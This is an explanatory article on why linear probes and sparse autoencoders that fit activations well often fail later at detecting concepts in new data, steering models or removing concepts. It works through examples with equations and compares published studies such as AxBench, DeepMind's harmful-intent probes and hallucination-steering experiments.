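# Why linear probes and sparse autoencoders that succeed on their own tasks can fail in later use

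## What probes and sparse autoencoders are fitted to do

Researchers use linear probes and sparse autoencoders to study what a neural network represents internally. They fit both to the network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. A linear probe predicts a label from an activation, such as whether a sentence is true. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, in the hope that the entries match concepts a person would recognise. Both tools often do well at these tasks, but they are much less reliable when researchers later use them to detect a concept in new kinds of data, change a model's behaviour or remove a concept from the model.

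In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied $\pi_{0.5}$, a robot-control network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. They trained a linear probe to predict how much of the task remained from an activation in an early layer. The probe achieved an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They then edited the activation along the probe's direction, just far enough to raise the probe's estimate of progress by 20% of the task. The outputs of separate probes at later layers did not change, and the resulting actions stayed far from those at the corresponding later point in the demonstration. The test was small (five demonstrations, five edits each), but there was no sign that the edits had the intended effect.

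### A network cut in two

Networks of this kind compute in layers, each working on the result of the one before. Cut the network after any layer and it falls into two parts. The first part, $f$, turns the input $x$ into an activation $h$, and the second part, $g$, turns that activation into the output:

$$h = f(x), \qquad \text{output} = g(h).$$

The function $g$ is the downstream map. The researcher chooses where to cut, and a cut near the end leaves little computation in $g$.

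Today's language models are transformers, and $\pi_{0.5}$ has one at its core. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of up to several thousand numbers for each token. Every layer reads these vectors, computes an update and adds it on:

$$h^{(i+1)} = h^{(i)} + u_i\big(h^{(i)}\big).$$

Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. (Layers also move information between tokens, so strictly speaking $g$ takes the vectors at all positions. Writing a single $h$ loses nothing important here.)

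Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an early edit remains in the input to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. Later layers may still not respond to the edit, and a probe at a later layer may well miss it, because that probe has its own weights, which may point in a different direction.

### The probe's loss

To fit a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through $f$, stores the activations and leaves the network's own weights alone. For a yes-or-no concept the usual choice is logistic regression. The probe has one weight for each coordinate of the activation, collected in a vector $w$, and an offset $b$. It estimates the probability that the concept is present as

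$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

and fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy over $n$ examples with labels $y_i$ of 0 or 1:

$$L_{\text{probe}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big].$$

When a probe predicts a category, the loss penalizes confident wrong guesses most heavily. When it predicts a quantity, such as task progress, it outputs $w^\top h + b$ directly, and the loss measures how far that output is from the true value. Probes are deliberately simple because, as Lee and Kondor (2026) point out in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a sufficiently rich probe might succeed through its own capacity to learn, and its success would then be weak evidence about the network.

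Success means accuracy on held-out examples, or else AUROC, which is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked at truthfulness and sentiment in three language models and found directions with held-out AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. (They computed their directions from a formula instead of training a logistic probe.)

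Held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, so a high held-out score does not guarantee good performance on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differ systematically from the training examples. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object named in the robot's instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, but not the images, the output of their 0.95 probe hardly changed. The probe had most likely learned to predict progress from the images alone, which was good enough for the data it was fitted on.

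### The SAE's loss

An SAE has no labels to predict. In the standard form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, start from, an encoder turns the activation into a much longer list $z$ of latent strengths, and a decoder turns the list back into an activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

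ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent $j$ has a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which sets how strongly it fires, and a column $d_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its strength. The loss is

$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest latents. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, which fairly shows how closely related the two tools are.

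By the usual standards, a good SAE reconstructs accurately with few active latents, and its latents fire in patterns that someone can describe in words. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the first two standards guarantee little, since an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and reveal nothing. They also show that a description can score well when it is far too broad. One feature fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet the description "fires on *stop*" earned a high score.

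Neither loss contains $g$. Two networks with identical layers up to the cut would therefore yield the same probe and the same SAE from the same inputs and labels, even if their later layers made them behave very differently.

The later layers do influence the fit indirectly. Training shaped $f$ and $g$ together, so $f$ presumably tends to compute things that $g$ can use. Sometimes the labels also come from the model's own output. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles and labelled its activations by whether its final answer turned out to be right. By the end of the model's working, probes predicted this with an AUROC of about 0.94. They then added probe directions at all 22 of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. This corrected 3 answers out of 256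 and made 7 correct answers wrong. Ten changed answers are too few to show that the intervention did harm, but they give little evidence that it helped, even though the labels depended on $g$.

Researchers often check an SAE's effect on $g$ after training it. Gao and colleagues replaced an activation inside GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent SAE and ran the rest of the model. Its predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes some newer SAEs that include the later layers in the training loss, but standard SAEs do not.

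### Why one direction seemed enough

Researchers had a reason to expect that a direction good for reading a concept would also be good for controlling it. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space. Shi and colleagues give a formal version. If $c_j(x)$ is the degree to which concept $j$ is present in the input, there are directions $v_j$ such that

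$$h(x) \approx \sum_j c_j(x)\, v_j .$$

Suppose the $v_j$ have length 1 and are all perpendicular. Then $v_j^\top h$ equals $c_j$, so $v_j$ is a perfect probe. The same vector can also be used to change the concept, because adding $a v_j$ to the activation raises $c_j$ by $a$ and leaves every other concept unchanged. Then $g$ receives exactly what it would have received from an input with more of the concept in it.

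Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it is useful for a network to store concepts along directions. Layers consist largely of linear functions, so a neuron in the next layer can then pick out a concept in a single step. This is the best argument for expecting probes to find something the network uses, but it shows only that the next layer can read whatever a linear probe can, not that it does.

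The assumption that concepts have perpendicular directions is also unrealistic. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more concepts than that. But the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use such overlapping directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which they called superposition. In the small networks they trained, the directions for five features in two dimensions formed a pentagon once each feature was rare enough. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

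Concepts with overlapping directions interfere, so an active concept also produces a weak signal for its neighbours. This matters less when concepts are rare and the readout can ignore weak signals. Shi and colleagues give a small example in which two independent yes-or-no features share one axis, one stored as $+1$ and the other as $-1$. A linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either feature. A readout with a ReLU explains nearly all of it as the features become rare, because it is wrong only when both occur together. This is roughly why an SAE has many latents, a ReLU and a penalty for using too many latents at once.

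When concepts overlap, the best direction for reading a concept from an activation also differs from the best direction for writing it in. Suppose concept 1 lies along $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and concept 2 along $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Reading with $v_1$ picks up 0.6 of concept 2. A probe trained on enough data would learn something like $w = (1, -0.75)$, which gives 1 on $v_1$ and exactly 0 on $v_2$. But $w \approx 1.56\,v_1 - 0.94\,v_2$, so adding $w$ to an activation raises concept 1 and also lowers concept 2 by about 60% as much. The negative $v_2$ term that makes $w$ better than $v_1$ for reading concept 1 therefore makes it worse for writing.

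The difference-of-means direction $\Delta\mu$, the mean activation of examples with a concept minus the mean of examples without it, makes no such correction. In the example it points along $v_1$, provided concept 2 is equally common in both groups. Sadeghi and Becker start from the same contrast. The direction that best separates the groups, measured by the ratio of variance between them to variance within them, is $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-group covariance, which describes how activations vary when the label stays fixed. This direction generally differs from $\Delta\mu$. An SAE has some protection from this mismatch because it has separate vectors for the two jobs, an encoder row for detecting and a decoder direction for writing. The mismatch arises in the activations, before $g$ is involved.

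### Editing an activation

Steering means changing an activation during a forward pass in order to change the output. In the simplest version, the researcher picks a vector $v$ and a strength $a$, replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + a\,v,$$

and lets the rest of the network run on $h'$. A common practice is to train a probe and reuse its weight vector as $v$, which *RAPTOR* (2026) refers to as "probe-then-steer".

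With an SAE, the usual edit is to clamp a latent. Jørgensen and Hansen set out the steps. Encode the activation and note the reconstruction error $e = h - \hat h$. Set latent $j$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, leave the other latents as they were, decode, and add $e$ back so that whatever the SAE failed to capture is still there. Most of this cancels, and what remains is

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_j)\,d_j .$$

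So clamping is steering along the decoder direction, with a strength that depends on how active the latent already was.

To ablate a direction $\hat w$ of length 1, *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses the standard formula $h' = h - (h^\top \hat w)\,\hat w$, which removes the activation's component along $\hat w$. Ablating an SAE latent means clamping it with $\alpha = 0$. Researchers use ablation to test whether the network was using the direction, by seeing what breaks, or to suppress a concept they don't want.

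Any of these edits can change more than intended. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, illustrate this with the sentence opening "He is my". An ideal edit from male to female would move the probability of "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. If "friend" becomes more likely, that is an off-target effect.

Steering vectors are hard to compare because a stronger push also has larger off-target effects. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured how far each edit shifted the model's predictions on unrelated text and compared directions at equal shift. For truthfulness, their best probing direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, it did about as well. The probes read both concepts almost perfectly, so a probe's score evidently isn't enough to tell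 how well its direction will steer.

### Two meanings of "downstream"

The literature uses "downstream" for two different things. The downstream map is $g$, the rest of the network. A downstream task is a use to which someone later puts a fitted probe or SAE, such as detection on new data, steering or removal. A downstream task need not involve the downstream map, and detection does not. A detector computes

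$$w^\top f(x) + b$$

and stops there. Swap in a different $g$ and every detection result stays the same. If a probe fails to recognise its concept in OOD data, the later layers did not spoil anything. Someone who still wants to blame the neglect of $g$ has to argue for an extra step, perhaps that the concepts $g$ relies on keep their directions better when the data change.

The result that matters in steering and ablation is $g(h')$, and the probe's own output does not predict it. Adding $a w$ to an activation raises $w^\top h$ by $a\lVert w\rVert^2$ in any network, whether or not any later layer uses $w$. The same probe can therefore be a good detector but useless for steering, so *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scores the two abilities separately.

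For example, Bhardwaj and colleagues also used their early-layer robot probe as an alarm, which flagged a run when the probe's progress reading fell too far below what they expected for the time elapsed. On deliberately degraded camera images, the alarm was competitive with detectors trained on labelled failures. The alarm depended only on $f$. Their attempt to push the robot forward along the same direction also depended on $g$, and it failed because $g$ did not respond.

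## The reported failures in detection, steering and removal

Researchers have reported failures in detection, steering and removal, as well as some clear successes. The detection failures are the simplest to interpret because the model's later layers don't affect them.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a practical task on which SAEs would at least match simpler methods. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (text meant to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse). A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a 9-billion-parameter chat model from Google.

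The training data contrasted harmful requests from the HarmBench test collection with everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers wrapped some harmful prompts in one of four jailbreaks. They made others harmless by changing the task, for example by asking the model only to count the words. For the OOD set, they took prompts from other sources and used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks (repeating the text in capitals and listing synonyms). The training set had 4,046 examples and the OOD set had 3,850.

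They expected SAEs to have an advantage. A dense probe, meaning an ordinary linear probe on the raw activation, can draw on thousands of coordinates, so it can easily pick up accidental differences between the two groups of prompts. A probe that uses only a few SAE latents has fewer ways to pick up such differences, provided the latents match concepts the model uses.

The dense probe instead generalized better, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the OOD set. No single latent could fit even the training set well. Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on in-distribution data but noticeably worse on the OOD set. Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs, which they had trained on ordinary text, lacked latents for conversation, so they trained them further on chat data. This closed only about half the gap.

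They also fitted a dense probe to the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ instead of to $h$. With the original SAEs, this lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the OOD set. The SAEs had evidently discarded information that mattered little for familiar prompts but was useful for new ones. An ordinary held-out test can therefore fail to reveal that an SAE has lost information needed for later detection.

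Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and guess that more than one is true. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help a sparse probe. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts poorly or missed some of them. Or its latents for the accidental differences may be just as good as its latents for real signs of harm.

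The comparison slightly favoured the dense probe, which benefited from a data clean-up that the SAE had made easier. While checking their data, the researchers found an SAE latent for question marks that separated the two groups well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this cue and similar ones before the final comparison. They still concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, and their team gave SAE research a lower priority.

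That comparison covered one concept in one model. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline had made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The competing methods used raw activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

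With so many SAEs and settings to try, some SAE probe will usually score best on a given test set by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's options improved results. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

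They then tested the probes on poorer data, where a good set of concepts should help most. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. For flipped labels, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation labels were corrupt too. SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions. SAE probes did do better on some individual datasets, but not predictably enough to improve the results of the selection procedure.

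They also used eight datasets to test covariate shift, where the inputs change but the concept stays the same. For example, they translated some of the texts or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression on these tests.

One of these tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The eight latents that best separated the training examples included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the OOD score by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on a second. On a third task, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight latents, so irrelevant latents explain at most part of the problem.

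### Dense probes can fail on new data too

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found that dense probes are not always safe to use on new data, despite what the DeepMind result might suggest. They studied a more abstract concept, answerability, which is whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. They trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages paired with questions that the passage may or may not answer. On held-out SQuAD examples, dense probes were right about 90% of the time and the best single latents of a Gemma 2 SAE about 80%.

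Results on four other datasets varied widely. In layer 31, both kinds of probe did well on equations in which a variable might have no value. The dense probe did badly on questions about celebrities, and the SAE latents did badly on yes-or-no questions, though a few latents matched the dense probe on a dataset much like SQuAD.

"Answerable" means something different in the celebrity questions than in SQuAD, where a question is answerable if the passage contains the answer. The celebrity prompt mentions an article about an actor and asks whether the model knows the actor's age, which the model has to recall from memory. The question counts as answerable if the name is that of a real star and unanswerable if the researchers made the name up. There is little reason to expect a probe that had learned to detect whether the passage contains the answer to work on these questions.

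When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a latent with over 80% accuracy for every one, but the search on SQuAD had not found the latents that worked on the other datasets. Combining up to five latents improved the results on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

They also retrained the dense probe on ten different samples of SQuAD. The ten directions were very similar, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied a lot. This makes sense if the other datasets vary along directions in which SQuAD hardly varies. The training examples do little to constrain a probe's weights along those directions, so small differences between samples can greatly change its accuracy on the other datasets.

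### Detectors that kept working

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a case where SAE probes did better than the alternatives. Goodfire is an interpretability company, and Rakuten is a Japanese technology company that wanted to filter personal data, such as names and addresses, out of messages to its AI agent. For privacy reasons, the developers could not train on real messages, so they trained on synthetic ones without knowing whether the detector would work on real ones.

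Their detector, which Rakuten put into use, runs a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the main one. It encodes the small model's activation for each token with an SAE of 32,768 latents and passes the latents to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. On real messages, the detector found more of the personal data than the same kind of detector using raw activations. It also lost less of its accuracy between synthetic and real messages.

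The report also gives the SAE probe an F1 score (which accounts for both missed items and false alarms) of 96%, compared with 51% for the same language model when asked to find the personal data. This is a good argument for reading activations, but it doesn't compare SAEs with ordinary probes. A smaller model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task did as well as the SAE probe on exact matches and better on partial ones. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders can't easily repeat a test on private messages.

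Still, Goodfire's result may not contradict the negative results. Goodfire notes that its detector judged single tokens rather than whole prompts, that the shift in the data may have been larger, and that its SAE had fewer latents relative to the model's size than most earlier SAEs. Much of the text was also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. On English text alone, the SAE probe had no advantage over the ordinary probe. The classifiers were also not linear, so the result provides little evidence about linear probes.

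*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) keeps the data fixed and changes the model. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The reasoning model was made by distillation, which here means training on text that a stronger model wrote. A probe can work on a successor only if the successor's activations still separate safe from unsafe prompts along the probe's direction.

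The difference between the mean unsafe and mean safe activation had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC of the transferred probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, the prompt set that supplied the training data. On a second prompt set, from sources not used in training, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A probe responds only to the component of an activation along its own direction. If the difference between the classes had only rotated away from that direction by an angle $\theta$, the probe would have kept a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation, or 0.82 to 0.86 for the distilled models. It kept 0.88 to 0.98. Most of the gap between the classes therefore remained, which probably explains why the ranking of the prompts barely changed.

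The probes partly detected the appearance of harm. XSTest pairs prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". The probes beat a text-only classifier on XSTest by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On the second set, they beat it by 0.03 to 0.20 and flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were not. Any near-perfect score for harmful intent should therefore be checked carefully, although Smith and colleagues' test did include prompts that only look harmful.

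### Good detection and poor steering

The clearest evidence that success at detection does not ensure success at steering comes from *AxBench*, in which Wu and colleagues tested the same methods on both tasks. They used the Gemma 2 chat models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and tested two layers in each. For each of 500 concepts, they trained each supervised method on 72 examples with the concept, written by another language model, and 72 without it. The detection test included difficult cases, such as texts that use a related word in a different sense.

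To test steering, the researchers added each method's vector to the activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. This matters because stronger steering always made the model worse at following instructions. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

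These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

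The linear probe and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers about two and a half times as well. Neither steers nearly as well as a prompt that asks the model to include the concept.

The two SAE rows are also informative. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE latents, and they acknowledge that these descriptions are often shallow. When they ignored the description and chose the latent that best detected the concept in the training examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The steering score did not improve at all. Bad labels can therefore explain much of the SAEs' poor detection, but correcting them this way did nothing for steering. (A 2026 rebuttal disputes the benchmark's verdict on SAEs.)

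The probe steers poorly and difference of means steers much better, although neither method takes the later layers into account. At least part of the gap must therefore come from something other than that omission, such as the mismatch between reading and writing directions when concepts overlap.

Two of the methods run the model's later layers during training. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one vector for both detection and steering. It edits the activation, runs the rest of the model and adjusts the vector to make the example responses more likely. It steers far better than any other vector in the table. The supervised steering vector is also trained by running the rest of the model on the edited activation, but it has the lowest steering score. The two methods differ in other ways, including how they set the strength of the edit, so comparing them doesn't isolate the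 cause of the gap. It does show that running the later layers during training isn't enough to make a vector steer well.

### Correcting hallucinations

Two studies from 2026 tried to correct a model's hallucinations by steering, and their results could hardly be further apart.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models (117 million to 7 billion parameters) 500 trivia questions each. They trained probes to predict from the activations whether an answer would be wrong. They then steered the models by adding a direction to the activation in one layer, just before the first word of the answer, at six strengths (three positive and three negative). Steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

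The probes that failed at steering were not very good at detecting errors either. Their best AUROC ranged from 0.583 to 0.726 across the models. In the five largest models, the probability the model gave its own answer predicted errors better than the probe did, by up to 0.101 according to the results table (the abstract gives 0.157).

The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations of right and wrong answers, not the probe's weight vector. The researchers computed this difference in a compressed version of the activation space and mapped it back. The resulting vector is close to the kind that did better than the probe in *AxBench*, so replacing probe weights with a difference of means does not always help.

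Roy and colleagues give two explanations for the result and say they cannot choose between them. The direction may accompany hallucination without helping to cause it. Or the intervention may have been miscalibrated, since they edited only one position in one layer, and a better-designed edit might have worked.

The exact zero gives some support to the second reading. Even the best model got more than 170 questions wrong, and if steering had changed many of those answers to other plausible ones, a few should have been right by chance. More likely, steering either changed very little or ruined the output. It would help to know how often the answers changed. Steering towards "correct answer" also can't supply a fact the model never learned.

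Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied an agent that browses live websites, built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step, the agent must choose from a list of the actions available on the page. In about a third of 2,071 steps, it produced an action not on the list, such as typing into a search box that did not exist. A probe predicted these invalid actions with an AUROC of 0.80 before the agent had written anything, and probes did better once it had begun to write the action.

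The researchers steered with the weights of a probe from layer 17, at the point where the agent starts to name the page element, pushing the activation towards the "valid" side. At the best strength, this fixed 85.4% of the hallucinated actions and spoiled 7.0% of the valid ones. At twice that strength, it fixed none and spoiled almost all of the valid ones. Steering before the agent had written anything fixed at most 41.5%, and steering a little later, where it begins to write the element's name, fixed at most 46.3%. Probes could detect the hallucination at all three points, so the researchers could not have chosen where to steer from detection alone.

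The task helps explain why this worked when the trivia experiment did not. A fix only required the agent to choose an action from the list in its prompt, even a bad one, and the agent needed no knowledge beyond what it had just read.

Aghzal and colleagues then changed the prompt's list of actions from JSON to a numbered list. The same vector now fixed 58.1% of the hallucinations and still spoiled 7.0% of the valid actions. Judging by the percentages, the tests involved only about 41 hallucinated actions with JSON and 31 with the numbered list, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But steering did worse with the numbered list at all three strengths they compared.

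The probes also became much worse at detecting hallucinations in the new format. This suggests that activations in the first part of the network had changed enough that the old direction no longer matched the concept as well. The later layers may also have contributed, but the drop in steering alone is not enough to establish that. In *AxBench*, by contrast, the probe detected the concept well and steering still failed.

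### Removing a concept

Before SAEs became popular, researchers used probes to remove concepts, often to make models fairer. They reasoned that a model whose activations contained no trace of a person's gender, for example, could not discriminate by gender. One common method trained a probe for the concept, removed the probe's direction from every activation, and repeated both steps on what was left until a new probe did no better than guessing. Another method trained the network itself to make such a probe fail.

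In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued that post-hoc and adversarial methods for removing a concept from a model's representations can do more harm than good. These methods may not remove all of the concept, and in the worst case they destroy all the information the model needs for its task. Kumar et al. attributed the problem to the use of a probe as a stand-in for the concept. They proved that a probe is likely to use other features as well, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Experiments on synthetic data, sentence pairs and tweets agreed with this.

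Suppose, for example, that an activation has two coordinates, $s$ for the concept and $t$ for something the task needs. Each is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the two agree in every training example, so the examples lie at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. A probe that uses only $s$ separates them perfectly, but one that weights both coordinates equally has a boundary farther from the examples ($\sqrt 2$ instead of 1), and standard fitting methods favor the larger distance.

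Removing the probe's direction, $(1, 1)/\sqrt 2$, moves both training points to $(0, 0)$, which erases the task information along with the concept. It also fails to remove the concept from a new input at $(1, -1)$, which is perpendicular to the direction and so passes through unchanged. In real data the two features would agree less often, and the damage would usually be less extreme.

Removal can fail even when the concepts are uncorrelated, as long as their directions overlap. Take again a concept along $v_1 = (1, 0)$, another along $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the probe $w = (1, -0.75)$, which detects the first and ignores the second. Scaled to length 1, the probe's direction is $\hat w = (0.8, -0.6)$. Removing it from $v_1$ gives

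$$v_1 - (v_1^\top \hat w)\,\hat w = (1, 0) - 0.8\,(0.8, -0.6) = (0.36, 0.48) = 0.6\,v_2 .$$

After the removal, the activation that later layers receive for an input with the first concept resembles that for an input with a weaker version of the second. The probe's reading is exactly zero, so anyone who checked only the probe would think the removal had worked. This harm is present in the activation before $g$ is applied, but how much it affects the output depends on $g$.

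There is less evidence on removal with SAEs, and it is mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues mention one result each way, both from 2024. Farrell and colleagues tried to suppress a model's knowledge about bioweapons by fixing the related latents at set values, but this worked less well than simpler methods. Karvonen and colleagues found that, with few labelled examples, ablating SAE latents worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, in its code. Smith and colleagues consider the second case rather niche, because an SAE can probably capture a concept as simple as "this is a regular expression" easily.

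### The results side by side

The last column of this table shows whether the later result depends on $g$.

| Study | Original task | Later use | Through $g$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, SAE probes | Nearly perfect on familiar prompts with about 20 latents | Worse on unseen jailbreaks | No |
| Smith and colleagues, dense probe | AUROC 1.0 | AUROC 0.999 on unseen jailbreaks | No |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Slight average loss from adding SAE probes | No average gain with poor data; often worse than logistic regression on shifted data | No |
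| Heindrich and colleagues | Accuracy about 0.8 (latents) and 0.9 (dense probes) | Ranges from good to poor on other datasets | No |
| Goodfire | SAE probes ahead on synthetic data, except in English | SAE probes ahead of ordinary probes on real messages | No |
| Tsatsos | 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC above a text-only classifier | AUROC changes by −0.011 to +0.027 in successor models | No |
| Wu and colleagues, linear probe | AUROC 0.940 | Steering score 0.098 out of 2 | Yes |
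| Wu and colleagues, SAE latent chosen by detection | AUROC 0.917 | Steering score 0.157 out of 2 | Yes |
| Roy and colleagues | AUROC 0.583 to 0.726 | No wrong answers corrected | Yes |
| Aghzal and colleagues | AUROC 0.80 before the agent writes, higher afterwards | 85.4% of hallucinations fixed; 58.1% after a format change | Yes |
| Kumar, Tan and Sharma | Up to 100% accuracy | Concept partly remains; task information can disappear | Yes, but the harm is already in the activation |

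## The case that ignoring the later layers causes the failures

Some researchers think probes and SAEs can fail in later use because their losses leave out $g$, the later layers. They argue that a method based only on activations tends to find *features of the activations* instead of *features of the model*, and that the two can differ greatly.

Features of the activations are whatever best explains the statistics of the activations at one layer. They could be defined more precisely as the set of features that gives the shortest description of the activations, in bits. Features of the model, by contrast, are the variables the model uses in its computations. One could look for them by treating each candidate feature as a node in a graph, drawing an edge wherever one feature helps to compute another, and preferring the set of features with the simplest graph. The activations at a single layer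 don't include the edges that lead out of that layer, so they aren't enough to determine which graph is simplest.

### Structure that the model does not use

Proponents make their case mostly through small invented examples. In one, a model takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and computes a function of them. Every data point lies on a complicated curve, so $x$ and $y$ are closely linked, but the model doesn't use this link. The curve will still show up in the activations because they are transformed inputs. A researcher who finds it might well mistake it for something the model has learned.

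Real data contain far more regularities than a finite model can learn to use. Many of these will remain in the activations, so fully describing the activations could be harder than describing the model.

This example also suggests how ignoring $g$ might matter for detection, even though detection doesn't directly involve $g$. A probe can estimate $x$ from $y$ as long as the data stay on the curve, but it will fail on new data that leave the curve, even though the model still computes the same function. So structure that the model ignores may be peculiar to one dataset, and a probe that relies on it would be fragile. This is plausible, but models can also rely on accidental patterns in their training data, so a probe restricted to what $g$ uses might be fragile too.

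SAEs can also divide the right structure into the wrong pieces. Suppose the activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 latents might divide it into 500 short segments. The model might instead use 100 directions, spaced more coarsely than the SAE's along most of the curve but more finely along the few stretches that matter to its later computations. The activations alone don't show which stretches those are. Proponents report that SAEs trained on the input to the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model, divide the curve that encodes a token's position in the text into segments. This confirms that SAEs divide curves, but not that the model uses different pieces.

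In the best-known example, a layer represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Later layers use colour and shape separately, so the model's features are two colours and two shapes. An SAE with four latents could learn these four features, with two latents active on each input, or it could learn one latent per object, with only one active.

The penalty on latent strengths favours one latent per object. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1, each object lies at a distance of $\sqrt 2$ from the origin. A colour latent and a shape latent describe it with a total strength of 2, while a single latent for the whole object describes it with a strength of only $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly, so changing the weight of the penalty doesn't change which one has the lower loss.

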